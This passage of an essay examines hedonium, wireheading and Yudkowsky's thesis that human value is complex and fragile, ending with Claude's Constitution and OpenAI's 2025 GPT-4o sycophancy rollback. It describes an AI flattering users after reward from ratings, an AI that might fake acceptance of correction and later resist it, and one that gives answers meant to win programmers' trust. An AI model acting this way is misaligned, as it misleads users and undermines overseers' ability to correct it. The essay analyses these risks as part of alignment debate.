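Friendship, freedom and truth matter to this AI only through their effect on *h* and *c*. Suppose that connecting the programs so they can be real friends doubles *h* to 20 but raises *c* to 0.03. Then *h/c* falls from 1,000 to about 667, and the AI makes programs without friends. If *c* rises only to 0.015, *h/c* rises to about 1,333 and the AI connects the programs, at least until it finds a way to produce the same feeling with a lower *c*. A simulated friend with no inner life would probably be enough to produce that feeling.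 An AI that could not yet build wired brains or programs would look after all three goods, because ordinary lives would be its only source of happiness, and its programmers would have no reason to worry.

These results depend on the AI maximizing *total* happiness and being free to create new beings. If it could only improve the lives of the 100 people who already exist, it would not make hedonium, but it would still wire their brains, using 200 units of energy to raise their total happiness from 100 to 1,000. If it maximized average happiness, wired brains and programs would tie at 10, still above ordinary lives. The example also assumes that a program can feel something. If it can't, the true total in the last row is zero, and an AI that chose it would have filled the world with something no more valuable than smiley faces.

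A commenter on *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* suggested to Toby Ord that the greatest sum of happiness would probably involve turning everyone into wireheads in vats. More extremely, it might involve turning the universe into computers that repeatedly run one program simulating a person in a state of ultimate happiness. The commenter was sure Ord would agree that we do not want this, and asked whether he thought we *should* want it, or whether the greatest sum could come about in some other way.

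The question was a fair one for Ord in particular, because he tentatively accepted that the best life, ethically, is the one that leads to the greatest sum of happiness across all lives. Ethical hedonism alone doesn't lead to hedonium, because it concerns only what is good for each individual. You also have to believe that we should make the sum of happiness as large as possible, including by creating new beings to be happy. Yudkowsky had written in the essay that becoming "a pleasure center in a vat" would waste humanity's potential, which he wanted people to fulfill and not just feel they had fulfilled.

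Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought both failures to a much larger audience. Bostrom imagined an AI that paralyzes our faces into permanent grins when told to make us smile, and implants electrodes in the pleasure centers of our brains when told to make us happy. He added that it might achieve the second goal even better by copying our minds into computers and replaying a short recording of bliss forever.

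### In defense of hedonium

Most people who hear about hedonium find it repellent, and many treat that reaction as a refutation of hedonism. *Wireheading Done Right* argues that people use wireheading to end discussion in the same way, and suggests that they may reject hedonism partly because rejecting it makes them look sophisticated. The objection to ending discussion this way has some force, because someone who insists on ordinary lives in the energy example gives up 999,900 units of happiness that somebody would have felt, and none of the people who find bliss programs repellent have ever experienced anything like them.

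The philosopher David Pearce, in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, suggests that we dislike the idea partly because we expect to lose ourselves. If someone converted your body into utilitronium, the bliss would not seem to be yours. But he points out that people rarely complain that an orgasm lasts too long, or that they lost their sense of personal identity during it. He asks whether anyone would want a far more intense ecstasy to stop if it were available indefinitely.

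Even if nobody would want the AI to stop maximizing their happiness once it had begun, that doesn't show they were wrong to refuse beforehand. Yudkowsky refused the holodeck although he knew he would not regret entering it.

Another defense is that we confuse variety with quality. Repetition is boring in ordinary life, so we imagine that a universe full of one repeated experience would be boring too. But boredom is unpleasant, so hedonium by definition contains none. Suppose you can hear two different songs or the same song twice, and you would enjoy the second hearing exactly as much as a new song. If you still prefer the two different songs, you may be imagining extra pleasure from the change, which the example rules out.

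This is a good reply to anyone who rejects hedonium because it sounds dull. It doesn't show that only pleasantness matters, so a defender of hedonium needs another argument. One such argument has two premises. The first is that if one outcome is better than another, some difference between them must make it better. The second is that a full list of everyone's conscious states describes a situation completely. Together, these are supposed to show that only conscious states can make an outcome better or worse, and that the best outcome has the greatest sum of pleasant experience.

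Yudkowsky denied that conscious states describe a situation completely. He wrote that some of the properties he values are "not strictly reducible to subjective states even in principle". For example, if a scientist dies happy, believing she has discovered a law of nature, and nobody ever finds out that the law is false, a list of conscious states will not show that she was wrong.

One can save the claim by holding that physical and conscious descriptions are two complete ways of describing the same reality. The conscious description must then also include the fact that the law is false. But this means it includes facts unrelated to how pleasant anyone's life is, and we would need a separate reason to ignore them.

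Even if only conscious states matter, it doesn't follow that we should add up how pleasant they are. We can't tell how good a melody is by rating each note separately and adding up the ratings. Similarly, someone might think experiences matter partly because of how they fit together in a life, as when a person learns from a mistake or recognizes an old friend.

### Happy lives and gradients of bliss

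Many people who say they want a future with as much happiness as possible are imagining one with as many happy *lives* as possible. At present these goals are nearly the same, because the only beings we know of that feel pleasure have lives, and we can increase pleasure only by improving those lives or creating more of them. Advanced technology could separate the two. It might take far less computing power to simulate the second in which a runner realizes she has won, and to repeat it forever, than to simulate the years of training or even the race.

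A hedonist might answer that this is impossible, because perhaps only a being with memories, plans and a sense of time can feel pleasure. If so, maximizing pleasure would mean creating beings fairly like us. But then the case for creating whole lives depends on a technical fact about consciousness. Anyone who would be dismayed to learn that the runner's second could be pleasant on its own already values something about lives besides the pleasure in them. A hedonist can avoid the problem by counting pleasure only when it is part of a life, but then has to explain what a life adds.

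Pearce hopes for what he calls *gradients of intelligent bliss*, a condition between ordinary life and hedonium. Future people would still have better and worse moments, but even their worst would be richer than the best anyone feels today. They would keep most of their values, memories and preferences. The differences between moments matter because intelligence depends on responding to good and bad news, and a brain that receives the same maximal reward whatever happens can't do that. Pearce thinks even strict classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, must work for these gradients for the foreseeable future.

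In the long run, Pearce admits, classical utilitarians seem committed to utilitronium. They would have a duty to convert humans and other animals into it, and to launch self-replicating probes that spread it through the galaxy and beyond at nearly the speed of light. Since they have no good reason to count future happiness for less, they should start working towards this now, even if it is thousands of years away. He suggests that their view may therefore be a greater threat to intelligent life than negative utilitarianism, which aims only to reduce suffering and which people often suspect of favoring human extinction.

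Gradients of bliss would be a great improvement on ordinary life, but a happiness-maximizing AI would not choose them. Suppose each such life uses 10 units of energy, like an ordinary one, but has a happiness of 10. Then 1,000 units of energy produce a total happiness of 1,000, which is ten times as much as ordinary lives would produce but a thousandth as much as the programs would. Pearce argues that blissful beings must stay intelligent in order to look after the universe, but if a superintelligent AI looks after it, they don't need to be intelligent.

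Pearce also proposes a compromise, which he calls theoretically inelegant. Utilitronium could spread everywhere except a small region where intelligent beings live with their gradients of bliss. He expects that most people who reject utilitronium for themselves would not object to this, any more than they would object to someone converting a rock on the far side of the moon. Bostrom discussed a similar idea in *Superintelligence*, in which people keep the Milky Way while the other galaxies become hedonium.

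In the energy example, reserving 10 units of energy for one life of intelligent bliss leaves enough for 99,000 programs, and total happiness falls from 1,000,000 to 990,010. Somebody who cares a great deal about happiness and a little about other things should gladly accept this compromise. An AI whose only goal is to maximize happiness would refuse, because total happiness would be 9,990 lower. Some people who value other things would refuse too. They may place no value on a lifeless rock now, but they may hope that distant galaxies will one day contain worlds full of friendship and discovery, and the compromise would use up the matter those worlds need.

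## Whether human values are too complex to state, and whether AI can learn them

If happiness alone is a bad goal for an AI, its designers could add other goals, but it is hard to know when the list is complete. The philosopher William Frankena listed things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, justice, freedom, adventure, a good reputation and several kinds of happiness. Yudkowsky quotes the list in *Complexity of value*, a page he wrote for the explanatory website Arbital, to introduce a general thesis that grew out of his posts on happiness.

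*Complexity of value* is the thesis that what humans value cannot be compressed into one simple rule. Yudkowsky measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could specify those values. He supports the thesis with three claims. The first is that human values consist of many independent facts. The second is that no short rule generates those facts, so every attempt to reduce them to pleasure or some other principle fails. The third, which he calls the *fragility of value*, is that leaving out a small part of human values can destroy most of the value of the result.

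The thesis applies only to goals that programmers fully specify in advance. An instruction such as "find out what people want and do it" may be short, but an AI that follows it gets the missing detail from people. Yudkowsky calls this a "meta" solution and doesn't rule it out.

### Asking for worthwhile happiness

He illustrates the first claim with an imaginary conversation, which he calls a very bad example that may still help. A programmer wants an AI to produce "worthwhile happiness". The AI proposes filling the universe with tiny programs that only learn which actions bring them reward, and giving them high rewards. The programmer explains the mistake and supplies some labeled examples, and the AI then proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure center. After more explanation, it proposes a person in a holodeck. The programmer says that relationships have to be real, not just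 seem real, and the AI asks what a good relationship is.

Yudkowsky argues that the AI could not have worked out each correction from the earlier ones. This is doubtful for some of them, since a single principle, that people's feelings should respond to real things, rules out both the wire and the holodeck. The AI's last question is much harder because people disagree about how much honesty friendship requires and when loyalty becomes a fault, and nobody has a short rule that settles such cases. Yudkowsky thinks writing all this down by hand would be at least as hard as writing a rule for recognizing cats in pictures, which he considers impossible.

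A hedonist can accept the wired brain and end the conversation there, but still needs the first correction, because a program that counts rewards may feel nothing. Even if happiness is the only value, someone has to tell the AI what happiness is.

### The counting argument

Yudkowsky's reason for expecting every simple rule to fail is that most strings of data cannot be compressed. A string of 1,000 bytes has 8,000 bits, so there are 2^8,000 such strings. Two different strings cannot share the same compressed version, or nobody could tell which one to recover. At most 2^n strings can therefore have a compressed version exactly *n* bits long. For a saving of 10 bits, the fraction is at most

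2^7,990 / 2^8,000 = 1/2^10 = 1/1,024.

Yudkowsky writes that fewer than 1 in 1,024 of these strings can shrink to 990 bytes. This is true but greatly understates his case, because a saving of 10 bytes is 80 bits, which is possible for only about 1 string in 2^80, or roughly one in a trillion trillion. Only about 1 in 2^7,920 can shrink to a rule 10 bytes long.

The argument fails even with the corrected figure, because the count applies to strings chosen at random, and a hedonist denies that human values resemble a random string. The first thousand digits of pi look random too, but a short program prints them. Before Newton, astronomers had long tables of planetary positions, and someone could have used the same count to conclude that no simple law explained them. Yudkowsky thinks that learning about the world has a simple core, which is why people whose ancestors evolved to find fruit trees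 could later work out how planets move. He thinks values have no such core, but counting strings doesn't support that claim.

Evolution gives a better reason to think human values are complex. *Complexity of Value*, an overview on LessWrong, points to Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, which explains how they became so. Natural selection gave people hunger, curiosity, love for their children and many other drives that each helped their ancestors reproduce, rather than one overriding desire to have as many descendants as possible. Drives with such separate histories are unlikely to follow from one short rule.

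This is good evidence about what people want but weaker evidence about what is good for them, because evolution also gave people a desire for revenge, and few of us think revenge is worth having for its own sake. Toby Ord could accept the whole evolutionary account and remain an ethical hedonist.

### Leaving out boredom

Yudkowsky gave his best-known examples of fragility in *Value Is Fragile* (January 2009). In one, he imagines a mind with almost every human value except boredom, by which he means our desire not to do the same thing over and over. The mind finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time.

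Another mind has the right feelings but doesn't care what they are about. It feels as if it had made a discovery or helped a friend, without doing either, and so becomes its own experience machine. A third mind makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. These two minds correspond to the pill and the unseen screensaver in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, but the example about boredom adds a new value, novelty.

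Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind would not necessarily get bored the way people do, because trying new things is useful only up to a point. A mind with 10,000 dinners ahead of it might try a hundred dishes and then eat the best one 9,900 times. People also want some novelty for its own sake, though not in everything. Yudkowsky remarks in *In Praise of Boredom* that nobody would want to get bored with breathing.

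Since a mind without boredom doesn't suffer from repetition, the example persuades only people who already value variety in itself.

Yudkowsky writes on Arbital that an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness might produce none of the value, rather than 95% of it. For example, the missing 50 bytes might specify that someone has to be conscious to live a good life.

### How small an error is small?

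Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, thinks these omissions are the wrong kind of error to worry about. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she points out that you could call human faces fragile because a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face. But a system that has learned to produce faces from photographs almost never omits the nose. A child drawing a face from memory might leave it out, and a person writing down human values from memory might leave out a value. She suspects that writing values down was closer to how people imagined building AI in 2009.

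Each of Yudkowsky's examples leaves out one part of human value entirely. Learning from a lot of data usually produces many small errors instead, such as giving satisfaction slightly too much weight compared with joy. Grace doesn't see why such errors would be catastrophic, and adds that people's values also differ from one another. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reports her point with some sympathy, and notes that Yudkowsky's examples are all "pretty specific" ways for values to be slightly different.

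But small errors can matter more when an AI searches hard for the best outcome. Children may prefer the sweeter desserts on a menu, but a search for the sweetest possible substance would turn up a chemical that no child wants for dessert. Similarly, an AI's values might match ours on every ordinary outcome but differ on the extreme outcome that scores highest. Carlsmith calls this argument, known as *extremal Goodhart*, the closest thing he has seen to a formal case for fragility. It also exposes a gap in Grace's analogy. Her system produces typical faces, whereas a maximizer would search for the image that scored highest as a face, and such searches often produce patterns that no person would mistake for one.

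Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is conclusive, because someone still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. He also worries that it proves too much. Some of his friends would welcome a universe of repeated bliss or be content with experience machines, and by Yudkowsky's standard, their ideal futures contain almost nothing of worth. Two utilitarians who want hedonium might even disagree about which kind of pleasure to produce, and each would then see the other's universe as a waste.

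If slight differences in values are always fatal, hardly any human could safely control the future either. Carlsmith thinks many people would do far better than an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips. He suggests that part of the danger comes from letting any single agent decide everything, which people have long tried to prevent with checks and balances.

### Value as a product

In a 2025 essay in *Better Futures*, a series from the research organization Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill defend a milder kind of fragility. They describe a "common-sense utopia" where a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They argue that even this future could miss most of the value humanity might have achieved.

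One of their examples is a future full of "happiness machines", beings in a state of bliss without meaningful autonomy or growth. Someone who thinks knowledge and friendship are good in themselves may see almost nothing of value in that future. A hedonist may see a terrible waste in a future of rich, varied lives, because the same resources could have supported more bliss. So neither future is a safe choice if you don't know which view is right.

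Moorhouse and MacAskill model the value of a future as a product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each with a score between 0 and 1. If six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.02. Raising the third score to 0.90 would raise the product to 0.64. If the scores of *N* factors are independent and each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the expected product is 1/2^N. With five factors it is about 0.03, although the expected average is still 0.5.

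This shows clearly how one flaw could spoil a good future, and it fits Yudkowsky's idea that full value needs both a real discovery and somebody to enjoy it. But the fragility comes from multiplying the six scores. If they were added instead, one bad score would do limited damage. Treating the scores as independent may also make good futures look rarer than they are, because a society that cares about autonomy will probably care about diversity too.

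A future could also lose most of the possible value and still have a lot left. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that if they are right, we should prefer a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction to many futures that seem wonderful, even if those were guaranteed. They find this unintuitive themselves. Someone who would much prefer the wonderful future has a reason to doubt that value is so fragile.

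### Knowing and caring

In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2011) recommended that an AI learn human values in detail from people, since he did not expect anyone to write them down by hand. He warned on Arbital that learning might also fail, because the examples might not cover some of the distinctions that matter.

In October 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong that this part of the problem had turned out easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues had suggested. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best language model, could judge how good a described outcome was about as sensibly as most people. In one of Yudkowsky's old examples, you ask a wish-granting machine to get your mother far away from the center of a burning building, and it does so by blowing up the building. A language model can identify what is wrong with that outcome. Barnett thought that people now had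 a usable way to specify what they value and that the pessimists should become somewhat less pessimistic, though he didn't conclude that making AI safe would be easy.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. The hard part, he said, was getting an AI to *care* about it. He had made the same distinction in 2006, when he told Bill Hibbard that knowing what its programmers meant would not change an AI's goal.

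Both have a point. The distinction was old, but *Magical Categories* is largely about how hard it is to make an AI learn the right concept from examples. On that question, the evidence has favored Barnett. A current language model asked for worthwhile happiness would be very unlikely to suggest a universe of reward-counting programs.

This success makes the complexity of value less of an obstacle, but doesn't refute it. Let *K(V)* be the length of the shortest program that specifies human values, and let *K(V | T)* be its length when the program can consult a huge collection of human writing, *T*. *K(V)* may be enormous while *K(V | T)* is small, because the writing already contains most of the detail. *Constitutional AI Alignment*, a 2026 essay, similarly argues that a language model has learned human morality from trillions of words, so its makers need only a fairly short "pointer" to the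 right part of what it knows.

Yudkowsky worries about whether the AI will then act on the values the pointer refers to. He argues, in a passage that Carlsmith quotes, that reality "hits back" at false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions. Nothing similar corrects a goal that gives good results in every test and terrible results elsewhere. An AI that cares about people and one that only wants their approval may behave the same way as long as people can check everything.

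On Arbital he says we should therefore be suspicious of an AI that produces correct moral answers "from nowhere", since it may have learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it. Language models can get their answers from human writing, which weakens this particular suspicion, but those answers could still fail to guide what the models do.

### Writing values down after all

Anthropic now trains its language model Claude partly on *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the character Claude is supposed to have. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) mostly avoid fixed rules in it. They want Claude to have good values and to use its judgment in situations they did not foresee. Joe Carlsmith, one of the two lead authors, had already written about the fragility of value.

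Anthropic's guidelines ask Claude to give weight to a user's "long-term flourishing" as well as their immediate wants, and to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. They do not tell it to make users as happy as possible. Claude should avoid flattery and should not encourage reliance that isn't in a person's interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but someone who wants to improve should get help with learning. If a person depends on Claude for emotional support, it can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support too.

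This standard, like a preference theory, would support Yudkowsky in refusing the pill and could support Stock in taking it. But the constitution's concern for flourishing also allows for goods that people don't ask for. Askell and colleagues do not choose between theories of wellbeing, and a company whose customers disagree about those theories has good reason not to choose.

Whether training produces the character described in the document is a separate question. *What Even Is This Timeline*, a 2026 commentary on the constitution, describes the approach as a bet on how models generalize from their training. Such bets can go wrong in surprising ways. The commentary mentions models that learned harmless biographical facts about Hitler and then endorsed Nazi politics.

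Askell and colleagues admit that Claude may not always behave as they intend and that a version of it could have harmful values without anyone noticing. For now, they want Claude to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct it, even when it is confident it is right. This is a sensible precaution if values are fragile, because it lets people repair a mistake before it becomes permanent. But training has to instill this priority too, and an AI that only appeared to accept correction might resist when it mattered.

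### Pleasing users

Training can easily favor the wrong thing, as OpenAI learned in spring 2025. On 25 April it updated GPT-4o, the model most people were using in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, the company wrote that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had weakened the influence of another reward that had kept flattery in check.

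The usual tests looked good, and people who tried the update in small trials seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

A thumbs-up is a proxy for whether a user is pleased, which is at best a proxy for whether the user's life is going better. GPT-4o could presumably have explained why flattery can be bad for people, but its training had rewarded it for flattering them. The case supports Yudkowsky's distinction between knowing and caring. It offers less support for his claim that small errors destroy nearly everything, because OpenAI noticed the problem and withdrew the update within days. People would not have that chance with a superintelligence that resisted correction.

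AI companions raise the question of Yudkowsky's holodeck more directly. If a survey found that people who treat an AI as a friend are lonelier than other people, it wouldn't show that the companions made them lonely, because lonely people may be more likely to look for such companions. Even an experiment in which the companions cured loneliness couldn't settle whether a relationship has to be real to have its full value. Loneliness is a feeling, and Yudkowsky would have refused the holodeck even if it had made him feel perfectly loved.
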